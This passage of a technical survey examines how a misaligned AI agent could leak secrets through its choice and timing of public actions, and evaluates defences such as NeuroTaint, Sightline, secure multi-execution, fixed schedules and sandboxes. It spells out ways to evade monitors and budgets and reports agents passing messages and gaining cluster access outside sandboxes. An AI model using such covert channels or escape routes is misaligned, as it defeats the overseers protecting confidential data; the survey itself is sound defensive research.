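Xu, Li and colleagues (*Sightline*, 2026) found cases like this in ordinary programs that call a language model. They took 906 input-output pairs in which the model had been very confident, and reran each with several replacement inputs. In 84 cases where the input had affected the output, the main replacement left the output unchanged but another value changed it. An auditor should therefore try several secrets. Two are enough for a yes-or-no file, but nobody can try every 128-bit key, and an agent might signal only for certain keys.

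An audit that removes the secret to test its influence can also miss that influence if copies remain. Xu and colleagues proved that if the same content appears in two interchangeable places, removing either one alone has no effect. In their tests, a score based on removal normally ranked the relevant text above an unrelated passage at least 93% of the time. After they added two more copies of the text, this fell to between 54% and 69%, where 50% is chance. Agents often make such copies by restating what they have read. If the agent has written "the board accepted" in its notes, replacing the file leaves that information in the context, so the auditor has to rerun every step after the agent read the file.

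The auditor also has to compare whole sequences of actions. In the earlier example of the red and blue pages, only the combination of colours reveals the decision. Two colours on two sites give four combinations, but ten free choices among eight tools give over a billion sequences. The auditor could not estimate the frequency of each sequence and would have to guess which patterns to look for.

Some defences against hijacking replay the agent while it is running. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays it several times under each of four conditions, which pair the original or a masked user message with the original or a sanitised tool result, and measures how often the agent repeats the action. *AttriGuard* (2026) reruns the agent on a weakened version of the context and blocks a call if the rerun does not use the same function. If the function matches but the arguments differ, a second model decides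 whether the call still fits the user's task. This tolerance is sensible against hijacking because honest reruns often differ in detail. In the takeover example, however, both versions fetch a page and either page could fit the task, so the second model would probably approve the request.

### How NeuroTaint traces influence

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a tool that audits an agent's log after the run. The operator lists "sources", which are tools that may return suspect data, and "sinks", which are tools that could do harm. In the takeover example, the source would be the tool that reads the file, and the sink would be the tool that fetches pages.

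NeuroTaint builds a graph in which each tool call is a node and the links record which source data could have reached which later calls. It saves the labels along with anything the agent stores in memory, so it can connect a document from one session with an email from another several days later. Cai and colleagues distinguish three classes of flow:

- **Explicit content propagation:** part of the source appears in the arguments of the later call, perhaps reworded.
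- **Implicit control influence:** the source affects whether the agent makes a call, or which one, but none of its content appears in the arguments.
- **Asynchronous provenance reuse:** the source reaches the call through stored memory or a later session.

For each sink call, NeuroTaint first looks for explicit flows by checking whether the call contains a marker planted in the source, or shares wording or meaning with it. If it finds none, it gives another language model, the judge, the original history and a copy in which neutral text such as "No relevant information found" replaces the source. The judge predicts whether the agent would still make the call after this replacement. If it predicts that the agent would not, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow.

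A prediction uses 457 tokens on average, far fewer than hundreds of replays. But a judge without access to a misaligned agent's private rule cannot tell that page A means acceptance. It would probably rate a harmless public page as a plausible choice with or without the file. NeuroTaint also replaces only one source at a time, so it could miss a secret that appears in two documents.

### Results on TaintBench

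Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. The source influences the sink in half of the scenarios. NeuroTaint's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.928. A baseline modelled on FIDES, which mostly checks whether a path leads from source to sink, scored 0.522. That score is easy to beat, because a detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would score 0.667. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to block calls, not to work out afterwards what caused them.

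The next table divides the 200 scenarios with real influence by the main evidence needed to detect it. The last row contains the implicit flows.

| Main evidence | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Match with part of a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Counterfactual judgement | 40 | 37 | 17 |

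Cai and colleagues call these results an ablation but did not report a test with each component switched off. If the other checks would have found none of the 37 implicit flows, removing the judge would lower overall recall from 93.5% to 75%.

Finding 37 of 40 flows is a good result, but these flows may have been easier to spot than a choice between two ordinary pages. In the paper's main example, a poisoned search result tells the agent to send everything it has found to an outside address before running any code. The agent then calls a data-exfiltration tool instead of the one it normally uses.

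NeuroTaint also raised 16 false alarms in the 200 scenarios without influence. Fourteen of these came from scenarios where the action only shared a topic with the source, and it flagged every scenario of that kind. This is a serious weakness in the takeover example, because an employee might ask the agent to read the file and then look up merger law, and that request would match the file's topic whatever the board had decided. The overall false-alarm rate was 8%, so if one run in a thousand leaked, an auditor would face about 80 false alarms for each leak.

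The benchmark's labels come from the team that built it, although the team fixed them before comparing the tools and two members reviewed every scenario. The attacker can publish web pages or send emails but has no access to the model's weights, so no scenario involves a model that signals deliberately. Messages hidden in ordinary-looking text are also excluded. The judge's confidence is self-reported, and nobody has calibrated it against how often the judge is right. NeuroTaint also relies on the agent's written reasoning, where a misaligned model could give an innocent explanation for its choice.

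### Dropping the labels of inputs that had no influence

Estimates of influence can also reduce label creep. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed keeping only the labels of documents that influenced the output. Their system works in four steps:

1. The model produces an output from the full context.
2. The system looks for a lower label such that the same output would be almost as likely if the context contained only documents at or below that label.
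3. The model runs again on those documents alone.
4. The system returns the new output with the lower label.

"Almost as likely" means that perplexity rises by no more than a tolerance λ. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives each token in the output. With Llama-2 models and λ = 0.2, the system lowered the label in at least 17 of 20 agent conversations where this was possible.

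Perplexity is an average over tokens, so a single important choice can have little effect on it. Suppose a request is 20 tokens long and only one token differs between page A and page B. With the takeover file in the context, the model gives every token a probability of 1, so the perplexity is 1. Without the file, it gives the deciding token a probability of ½ and the rest a probability of 1, so the perplexity is 2^(1/20), or about 1.035. The increase is far below 0.2, so the system drops the file's label even though that token reveals the board's decision.

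The second run protects the secret because the system discards the original request and gets a new one from a model that has not seen the file. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that this holds even if someone misleads the influence estimate. Mistakes in the estimate mainly affect the quality of the answer. In a test on news articles with the smaller model, the system left out a source the answer needed in 23% of the cases where it lowered the label.

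A misaligned model could still exploit the decision to lower the label, which can leak information just as the screener's decision in RTBAS can. After an acceptance, the model could propose a request that would be likely without the file, and after a refusal, one that would be very unlikely without it. The system would lower the label and let the request through only after the acceptance. The threat model of Siddiqui and colleagues covers tampered documents and tools, not a misaligned model. They note that if the operator knows the required label in advance, the system can skip the search and leave out the more confidential documents from the start. This would also prevent the leak, because the choice of documents would no longer depend on the secret.

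Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, estimates influence from attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input. It learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention show that an input affected the output, and sets its threshold to miss about 1% of real influences on average. At that setting, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels on four open models.

The same researchers proved that low attention to an input does not guarantee that it had no influence, since an input the model barely attends to may still determine the output. Gradient-based measures have a similar weakness. On the 20% of outputs where the models were most confident, the original measure of Štorek and colleagues ranked an input that influenced the output above an unused one only 49% to 65% of the time.

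Sightline's 1% figure depends on new cases resembling the examples used for calibration, and they probably wouldn't if a model were hiding its use of a secret. Sightline also drops labels without rerunning the model, so a missed influence could let the original request through.

### Planted credentials and leakage over time

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) planted fake credentials among real ones and searched the agent's output for the fakes. If an attacker cannot tell m real credentials from k fake ones and leaks one at random, the chance of detection is k/(m + k) × (1 − β), where β is the chance that the search misses a leaked fake. With nine fakes for each real credential and a 1% miss rate, that is 89%. But a request for page A contains no credential, so the search would never flag it.

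Their leakage score is more relevant to cases where a secret influences the agent's output without being copied into it. At each turn of a conversation, a scoring model uses the agent's output to try to pick the real secret from 17 candidates. The better it does, the more bits the system adds to a running total. Once the total reaches its budget, the system blocks the output. With a budget of 10 bits, the system caught 45 of 50 synthetic conversations in which credentials leaked slowly. Methods that checked each message separately caught at most 6.

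In principle, the same score could detect a signal in the choice of page, because it measures whether the output helps identify the secret. But Chauhan and Revankar did not apply it to tool calls, and they warn that it can underestimate leakage. The scoring model would also have to learn the agent's signalling rule. A 10-bit budget would not protect a file that contains one bit, and an attacker could reset the total by starting a new session unless the operator kept a record across sessions.

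## Which designs close the choice and timing channels, and what do they cost?

An operator can close the choice channel by ensuring that the model choosing the agent's visible actions has not read the secret. The agent can commit to those actions before it reads the secret, or a separate copy of the agent that never receives the secret can take them. Both methods work even if the model is misaligned, but not for tasks in which the right visible action depends on the secret. Closing the timing channel usually also requires a fixed schedule, which slows the agent down.

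### Choosing visible actions before reading the secret

In the simplest design, the agent lists its visible actions before it opens any confidential file. Software outside the model then carries out the listed actions and ignores any later changes to the list. In the takeover example, the agent might commit to fetching page A and then page B. It makes the list without knowing the board's decision, so the list can't reveal that decision. This resembles Lampson's masking, except that the agent, rather than the user, chooses the pages.

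Costa and colleagues define a class of tasks that suit this approach. A task consists of a user's request, a set of tools, and a set D of datastores that the agent might find when it starts. For each datastore d, let S(d) be all the sequences of tool calls, ending in a final response, that complete the task. The task is data independent if the sets S(d) have at least one sequence in common:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

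A task is data independent if one fixed sequence of calls completes it whatever the data is. Forwarding the top three emails to a colleague is data independent, because the agent can pass the emails along in a hidden variable. Creating a calendar entry only if one of those emails asks for a meeting is data dependent, because only some mailboxes require the extra call.

Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks in AgentDojo by hand. The table shows percentages:

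| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data independent, variables are enough | 47.5 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Data independent, but an isolated model must read some text | 47.5 | 90.0 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| Data dependent | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

Overall, 77 of the 97 tasks are data independent. Many of the data-dependent banking tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it. Another banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. No fixed list of actions can do that, and anyone who noticed the password change could infer that the agent had found one.

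The definition is stricter than confidentiality requires, because it compares all tool calls and all data. Keeping a secret from outsiders only requires that the calls they can see stay the same across datastores with the same public data. For example, booking a private meeting room if the board accepted is a data-dependent task, but it leaks nothing to an outsider who cannot see the bookings.

An agent can still leak a secret through a data-independent task if it reads the secret before choosing its actions. If an employee asks for both pages, an agent that has already read the file could use their order to signal what the file says. The operator therefore has to make the agent commit to its actions and their order before it reads anything confidential.

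Committing to a complete list at the start also prevents the agent from adapting to what it finds on public pages. A more flexible rule lets the agent do its public research first, choosing each page in light of the last, and forbids public actions once it has opened a confidential file. This suits a briefing on the takeover, because the agent can research both outcomes before reading the decision, but not a task that must end in a public action based on the decision, such as issuing a press release.

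### Using a secret without reading it

Some tasks require an agent to use a secret but not to know it. The usual example is an access key for an online service. Willison (2026) describes Deno Sandbox, a product that gives code only a placeholder for the key. When the code sends a request to an approved site, software outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key.

An agent that works through such a sandbox cannot signal the key through its choices, because it never has the key. This protects some of the secrets most at risk with little overhead.

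*SecureClaw* (2026) applies a similar idea to confidential text. The agent's internal channels carry reference numbers instead of the text, and a separate check ties each outside action to a specific request before the action takes effect. SecureClaw reduced unauthorised effects to zero or nearly zero on three benchmarks, but that result does not measure what an agent's authorised actions reveal.

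Telling a model to keep a secret is a much weaker defence than withholding the secret. *AgentSecBench* (2026) therefore records whether the model can still see protected information after a defence is applied, as well as whether the model leaked it. A model that can still see the information may pass a leak test by following its instructions, but it could leak the information if it stopped following them.

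The placeholder must not reveal anything. A file called "acceptance letter", for example, would reveal the board's decision even if the agent never opened it. Placeholders don't help when the agent has to reason about the decision, for example to advise an employee on what to do next.

### Running one copy of the agent for each label

In 2010, Devriese and Piessens proposed secure multi-execution in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*. The system runs a program once for each label and controls what each copy receives and sends:

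- The low copy receives the public inputs. When it asks for a high input, it gets a default value instead.
- The high copy receives both the public and the confidential inputs.
- Each output comes only from the copy with the same label, so the system discards any public output from the high copy.

Suppose the agent in the takeover example fetches page A if the file holds 1 and page B if it holds 0, and the default value is 0:

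| File holds | High copy requests | Low copy requests | Observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Page A, discarded | Page B | Page B |
| 0 | Page B, discarded | Page B | Page B |

The high copy can still write a confidential report about the real decision. It can use the page the low copy fetched, because public information is allowed to flow to the high copy.

This works for a neural network even though nobody can analyse how it makes decisions. The low copy's actions depend only on its public inputs, its weights and its random numbers. If none of these depends on the secret, changing the secret cannot change the probability of any public action, so the agent satisfies probabilistic noninterference exactly. This holds whatever signalling rule a misaligned model invents, because the copy that talks to the public has no information about the secret.

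The guarantee depends on the software around the copies. The copies must not share a writable memory store, and a failure in the high copy must not restart the low one. The low copy must never wait for the high copy, or its delays could reveal the secret. The easiest way to ensure this is probably to let the low copy finish before the high copy starts. If the company trained the model on emails about the takeover, the low copy could still leak what it learned from them.

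### What multi-execution does to useful tasks

Secure multi-execution doesn't change the behavior of programs that were already secure (noninterfering), a property that Barthe, Crespo and colleagues call precision in *Secure Multi-Execution through Static Program Transformation*. An agent that always fetches page A after reading the file could therefore keep doing so, whereas a rule against network requests after file reads would stop it. According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), every known technique that secures programs without raising false alarms relies on some form of multi-execution.

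These techniques silently change the behaviour of insecure programs, which can confuse users. If an employee asks for the page relevant to the board's decision, the low copy will fetch the page for a refusal even when the board accepted, and the system will report no error because it is working as designed. An operator could reduce the confusion by telling the low copy that the file is unavailable instead of giving it a false decision.

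Sampling causes another problem, because two copies of an honest agent may make different random choices even when the secret is irrelevant. The low copy might fetch page B when the high copy needs page A. The public requests would still have the right probabilities, but the confidential report might be missing page A. Giving the high copy the low copy's complete transcript would fix most of this, because the high copy could continue from the low copy's work.

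When a task requires the secret, the low copy can sometimes cover every possibility by fetching both pages and leaving the high copy to use the relevant one. The number of fetches grows with the number of possibilities, so if the secret determines which of a thousand pages the high copy needs, the low copy has to fetch all thousand. If the high copy needs to search the web for a phrase from the confidential file, listing every possible search may be impractical.

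Running two copies also roughly doubles the computation, and more labels need more copies. Ten independent categories of confidential data, such as medical and financial records, can be combined in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. An operator would probably have to merge categories, which would restrict some data more than necessary.

In *Secure Multi-Execution*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld extended the method to allow declassification. A company could then release an answer about a confidential document to the low copy.

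No published agent system appears to run a full copy of the agent for each label. Of the systems described earlier, the closest is probably the one by Siddiqui and colleagues, which generates a new answer from less confidential documents. If the operator chooses those documents in advance, this second run serves much the same purpose as a low copy.

### Type-checking a plan written as code

A plan written as code can adapt to public information while keeping its public actions independent of secrets. As in SPA, the planner writes the whole program before anyone opens a confidential file, and a checker then applies the program-counter label.

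The checker rejects the original takeover plan but accepts this version, in which "report" is a high variable:

```
a := fetch(page A)
b := fetch(page B)
text := read(takeover file)
if text reports an acceptance then report := a else report := b
```

The plan fetches both pages before it reads the file, so the branch affects only the confidential report. A plan could also include the branch "if page A is unavailable then fetch page C". This branch depends on public information, so the checker allows a public request inside it. A fixed list of actions could not adapt this way.

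The planner must not have read the secret when it writes the plan. The one-line plans "fetch(page A)" and "fetch(page B)" both pass the check, because neither contains a branch or uses any confidential data. But a planner that already knew the board's decision could reveal it by choosing which plan to submit. Li and colleagues similarly point out that a tool's code need not describe how the agent chooses the tool's inputs.

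A checker could give the plan's text the same label as the planner's context. If that label is high, every public action in the plan would fail the check. This is safe, but it removes most of the advantage of using code, so it is better to have the planner write the plan before it reads any high-labeled data.

Another approach uses types to track capabilities. A capability is a value that code must hold to use a particular tool, such as the network. Each function's type lists the capabilities it may use, and the type checker can reject any function that handles confidential data and holds a capability for a public tool. Cocoon similarly forbids code inside its marked blocks from changing anything outside them.

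Capability checks prove that a function takes no public action while it is running. They do not by themselves prove that the function's answer has no effect on later actions:

```
answer := private_check(takeover file)
if answer then fetch(page A) else fetch(page B)
```

Here "private_check" never accesses the network, but its result determines which page the program fetches. The checker must keep a high label on the result and raise the program-counter label at the branch. Capabilities are therefore useful alongside information-flow types but do not replace them.

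A plan that passes these checks can still leak through delays and runs that never finish, as described earlier. Controls of this kind also cannot establish that an authorised decision is correct, as noted in *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey that covers CaMeL among other defences.

The practical drawback is that the planner has to foresee what the task will require. It cannot look up an unfamiliar company name online after finding it in a confidential report. A person could approve that search, but the approval would be a declassification because it would let the name leave the organization.

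### Fixed schedules for visible actions

A type-checked plan can still leak through timing if it does confidential work between two public requests. The operator can avoid this leak by sending all public requests before any confidential work begins. Otherwise, software outside the model can release the requests at times fixed in advance, such as page A at 10:00 and page B at 10:01. The observer then learns nothing from the times if each request is ready by its release time and the software keeps to its schedule.

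To be sure each request is ready, the operator has to allow for the slowest possible run. If analysing the takeover file takes two seconds after a refusal and up to ten minutes after an acceptance, every run has to wait ten minutes. The agent must also stop at ten minutes, even if it has not finished.

For an agent that sends messages throughout the day, the software can instead send exactly one request each minute, using a dummy when the agent has nothing ready. A task with ten requests then takes about ten minutes, and the system sends 1,440 requests a day even if the agent is idle. The dummies work only if the observer cannot tell them from real requests. Disguising the dummies is fairly easy when the observer sees only encrypted messages of equal length, but harder when the observer owns one of the websites.

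Adding random delays creates less overhead than releasing actions at a constant rate, but it leaves part of the timing channel open. Metere (2026) uses both methods in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* and states that only constant-rate release closes a timing channel deterministically.

### Predictive mitigation

Often nobody knows how long the slowest run will take. Askarov, Zhang and Myers proposed predictive mitigation for this situation in 2010. It lets the schedule change when a prediction is wrong, and limits how much those changes can reveal.

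A simple version for an agent starts by predicting one request per second. A mitigator, meaning software between the agent and the network, follows three rules:

1. If a request is ready early, hold it until the next scheduled time.
2. If a request is ready at the scheduled time, release it.
3. If no request is ready, double the interval and start a new schedule.

While the predictions hold, the observer could have worked out every release time in advance. New information comes only from the failures. After one failure the interval is 2 seconds, after two it is 4, and after k it is 2ᵏ. The first k failures must take at least 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1 seconds, so T seconds have room for only about log₂ T of them. Each failure happens at one of at most T seconds, which takes about log₂ T bits to describe. The total leakage through timing is therefore at most about:

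(log₂ T)² bits

The next table compares this with the most an agent could leak without mitigation, using one kind of request and a clock that counts whole seconds.

| Running time | Without mitigation | With predictive mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 3,600 bits | 140 bits |
| One day | 86,400 bits | 269 bits |
| One year | 31.5 million bits | 621 bits |

The limit does not depend on how the agent chooses its delays, so it applies to a misaligned model too. A more careful count roughly halves the figures in the last column, but the limit for one day is still above 128 bits. Predictive mitigation therefore protects a long document much better than an encryption key. It does not protect the board's decision at all, because the agent could reveal it by missing the first scheduled time only if the board had accepted.

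Repeated failures also make the agent very slow. After ten, it can send only one request every 17 minutes, and after sixteen, one every 18 hours. An honest agent would slow down this much too if it often had nothing to send, unless the mitigator used dummy requests. Resetting the interval to one second for each new task would restore the speed, but it would also give a misaligned agent more failures to signal with.

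### Budgets and standardised outputs

Some operators may prefer to accept a small leak and limit its size. Metere, whose company Enclawed develops such a system, describes a monitor that every outgoing text message must pass through. Its stages can let a message through, rewrite it, delay it or cancel it. The rewriting stages reduce the number of ways to express the same content, and the last of them uses another language model to rephrase the whole message.

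The monitor also tracks an allowance of bits for each destination. Suspicious content uses up the allowance, which refills at a fixed rate. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

To test the monitor, Metere used fifteen methods for hiding data in text, images and audio, each with a matching decoder. The score was the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits, which is the same quantity as Shannon leakage. Small samples tend to inflate this score, because a receiver who is only guessing will by luck get slightly more or fewer than half the bits right, and either counts as leakage. Metere therefore applied a standard correction.

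Measured capacity fell to zero on every channel except one, which used the overall brightness of images. The monitor could limit that channel but not remove it without ruining the images.

Zero here means that the receiver recovered nothing with the fifteen methods tested. A channel's capacity depends on the best possible method, so an untested method might still leak information. Metere does not claim to prevent every leak, and accepts that an agent can always reveal one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

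That bit is enough to leak the takeover decision. A request for page A or page B contains only an ordinary public address, so the monitor would find nothing suspicious to record in the ledger. It would instead need to count bits based on how many actions the agent could have taken. A free choice among eight tools would use 3 bits of the allowance, whichever tool the agent picked. If the amount depended on the tool, the moment when the allowance ran out could also leak information about the agent's choices.

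The allowance refills, so it limits the rate of a leak but not the total. Separate allowances for each destination also add up when the recipients share what they see. To protect a key, an operator should set one total limit for all destinations and not refill it until the key changes.

Standardising the agent's actions can reduce the leak without limiting how many it takes. For example, software could collect ten required requests and send them in alphabetical order, which would remove the 21.8 bits that their order could carry. The agent would have to prepare all ten before the software sent any, so no request could depend on the answer to another. If the agent could also choose which ten to send, that choice would remain a channel.

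The monitor degrades images and audio by default but exempts files that carry a valid digital signature from an approved program, such as one that draws charts. The signature shows which program made a chart, but not why the agent asked for it. A misaligned agent could therefore signal through its choice of chart, even if the drawing program worked as intended.

The monitor also treats failures inconsistently. For most stages, a crash while enforcing a rule makes the monitor cancel the message. If the rephrasing model is unavailable, however, the monitor lets the message continue without rephrasing. That keeps the service running, but an agent that could overload the rephrasing model could turn off rephrasing.

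### Separate hardware

Software methods usually don't cover signals that pass through shared hardware, such as the processor cache. OpenAI's agents communicated across virtual machines through such signals, so a secure multi-execution system should ideally run its low and high copies on separate computers. A one-way link could carry public pages from the low copy to the high copy, with no connection in the other direction. The high copy's processor load would then not affect the low copy's speed.

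The company would have to pay for a second computer, which for a large model could mean a second set of expensive AI chips. It would also have to be careful to keep the computers separate, because a shared storage system or package service could reconnect them.

Virtual machines are cheaper, but a capable agent may be able to escape from one. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security firm Trail of Bits, which concluded from a test that an ordinary virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. Even features that seem harmless, such as a display, give the agent more code to attack.

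*Guillotine* (2025), by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali, proposes a hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines) for containing models that may be trying to escape. A summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025) compares the design to the containment structures of nuclear power plants. The design uses hardware to enforce the limits, has fail-safes, and keeps the system disconnected from outside networks.

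Such isolation would stop the agent from fetching either page, but it would also prevent most of the work a company would want an agent to do. If a person carried the agent's answers out of the isolated system, the answers would become a legitimate channel, like the bill in Lampson's example. The agent could still signal through its choice among acceptable answers.

Companies are also under pressure to give agents more access. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic writes that it now considers it routine to give its model enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic argues that as agents become more capable, companies give up more by not using them.

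Separate sandboxes do not isolate agents that can write to the same service. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green discusses the OpenAI agents that left messages for one another in a package service. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green points out that these messages included instructions that changed what the recipients did. Personal agents could do the same through email, Slack or shared documents, which Green considers "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another.

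This is a serious objection to relying on sandboxes alone, because useful agents have to communicate. Separate hardware would not stop such a worm if agents could still read each other's emails. Label checks on those emails would help limit the spread of untrusted instructions.

Green also shows how much isolation depends on maintenance. OpenAI rebuilt the package service in early July without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

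The Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* in November 2026 for organisations that test the hacking abilities of AI systems. It warns them not to rely only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. It advises them to work out in advance how an agent might misuse its tools and network access, give it few permissions, and use credentials that expire quickly. It also advises them to practise emergency shutdowns, which is sensible because OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September.

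These measures mainly address agents that break into systems or misuse their access. Short-lived credentials also make slow leaks less useful. The guidance does not cover everyday use at a company, where an agent may read confidential files and fetch public pages.
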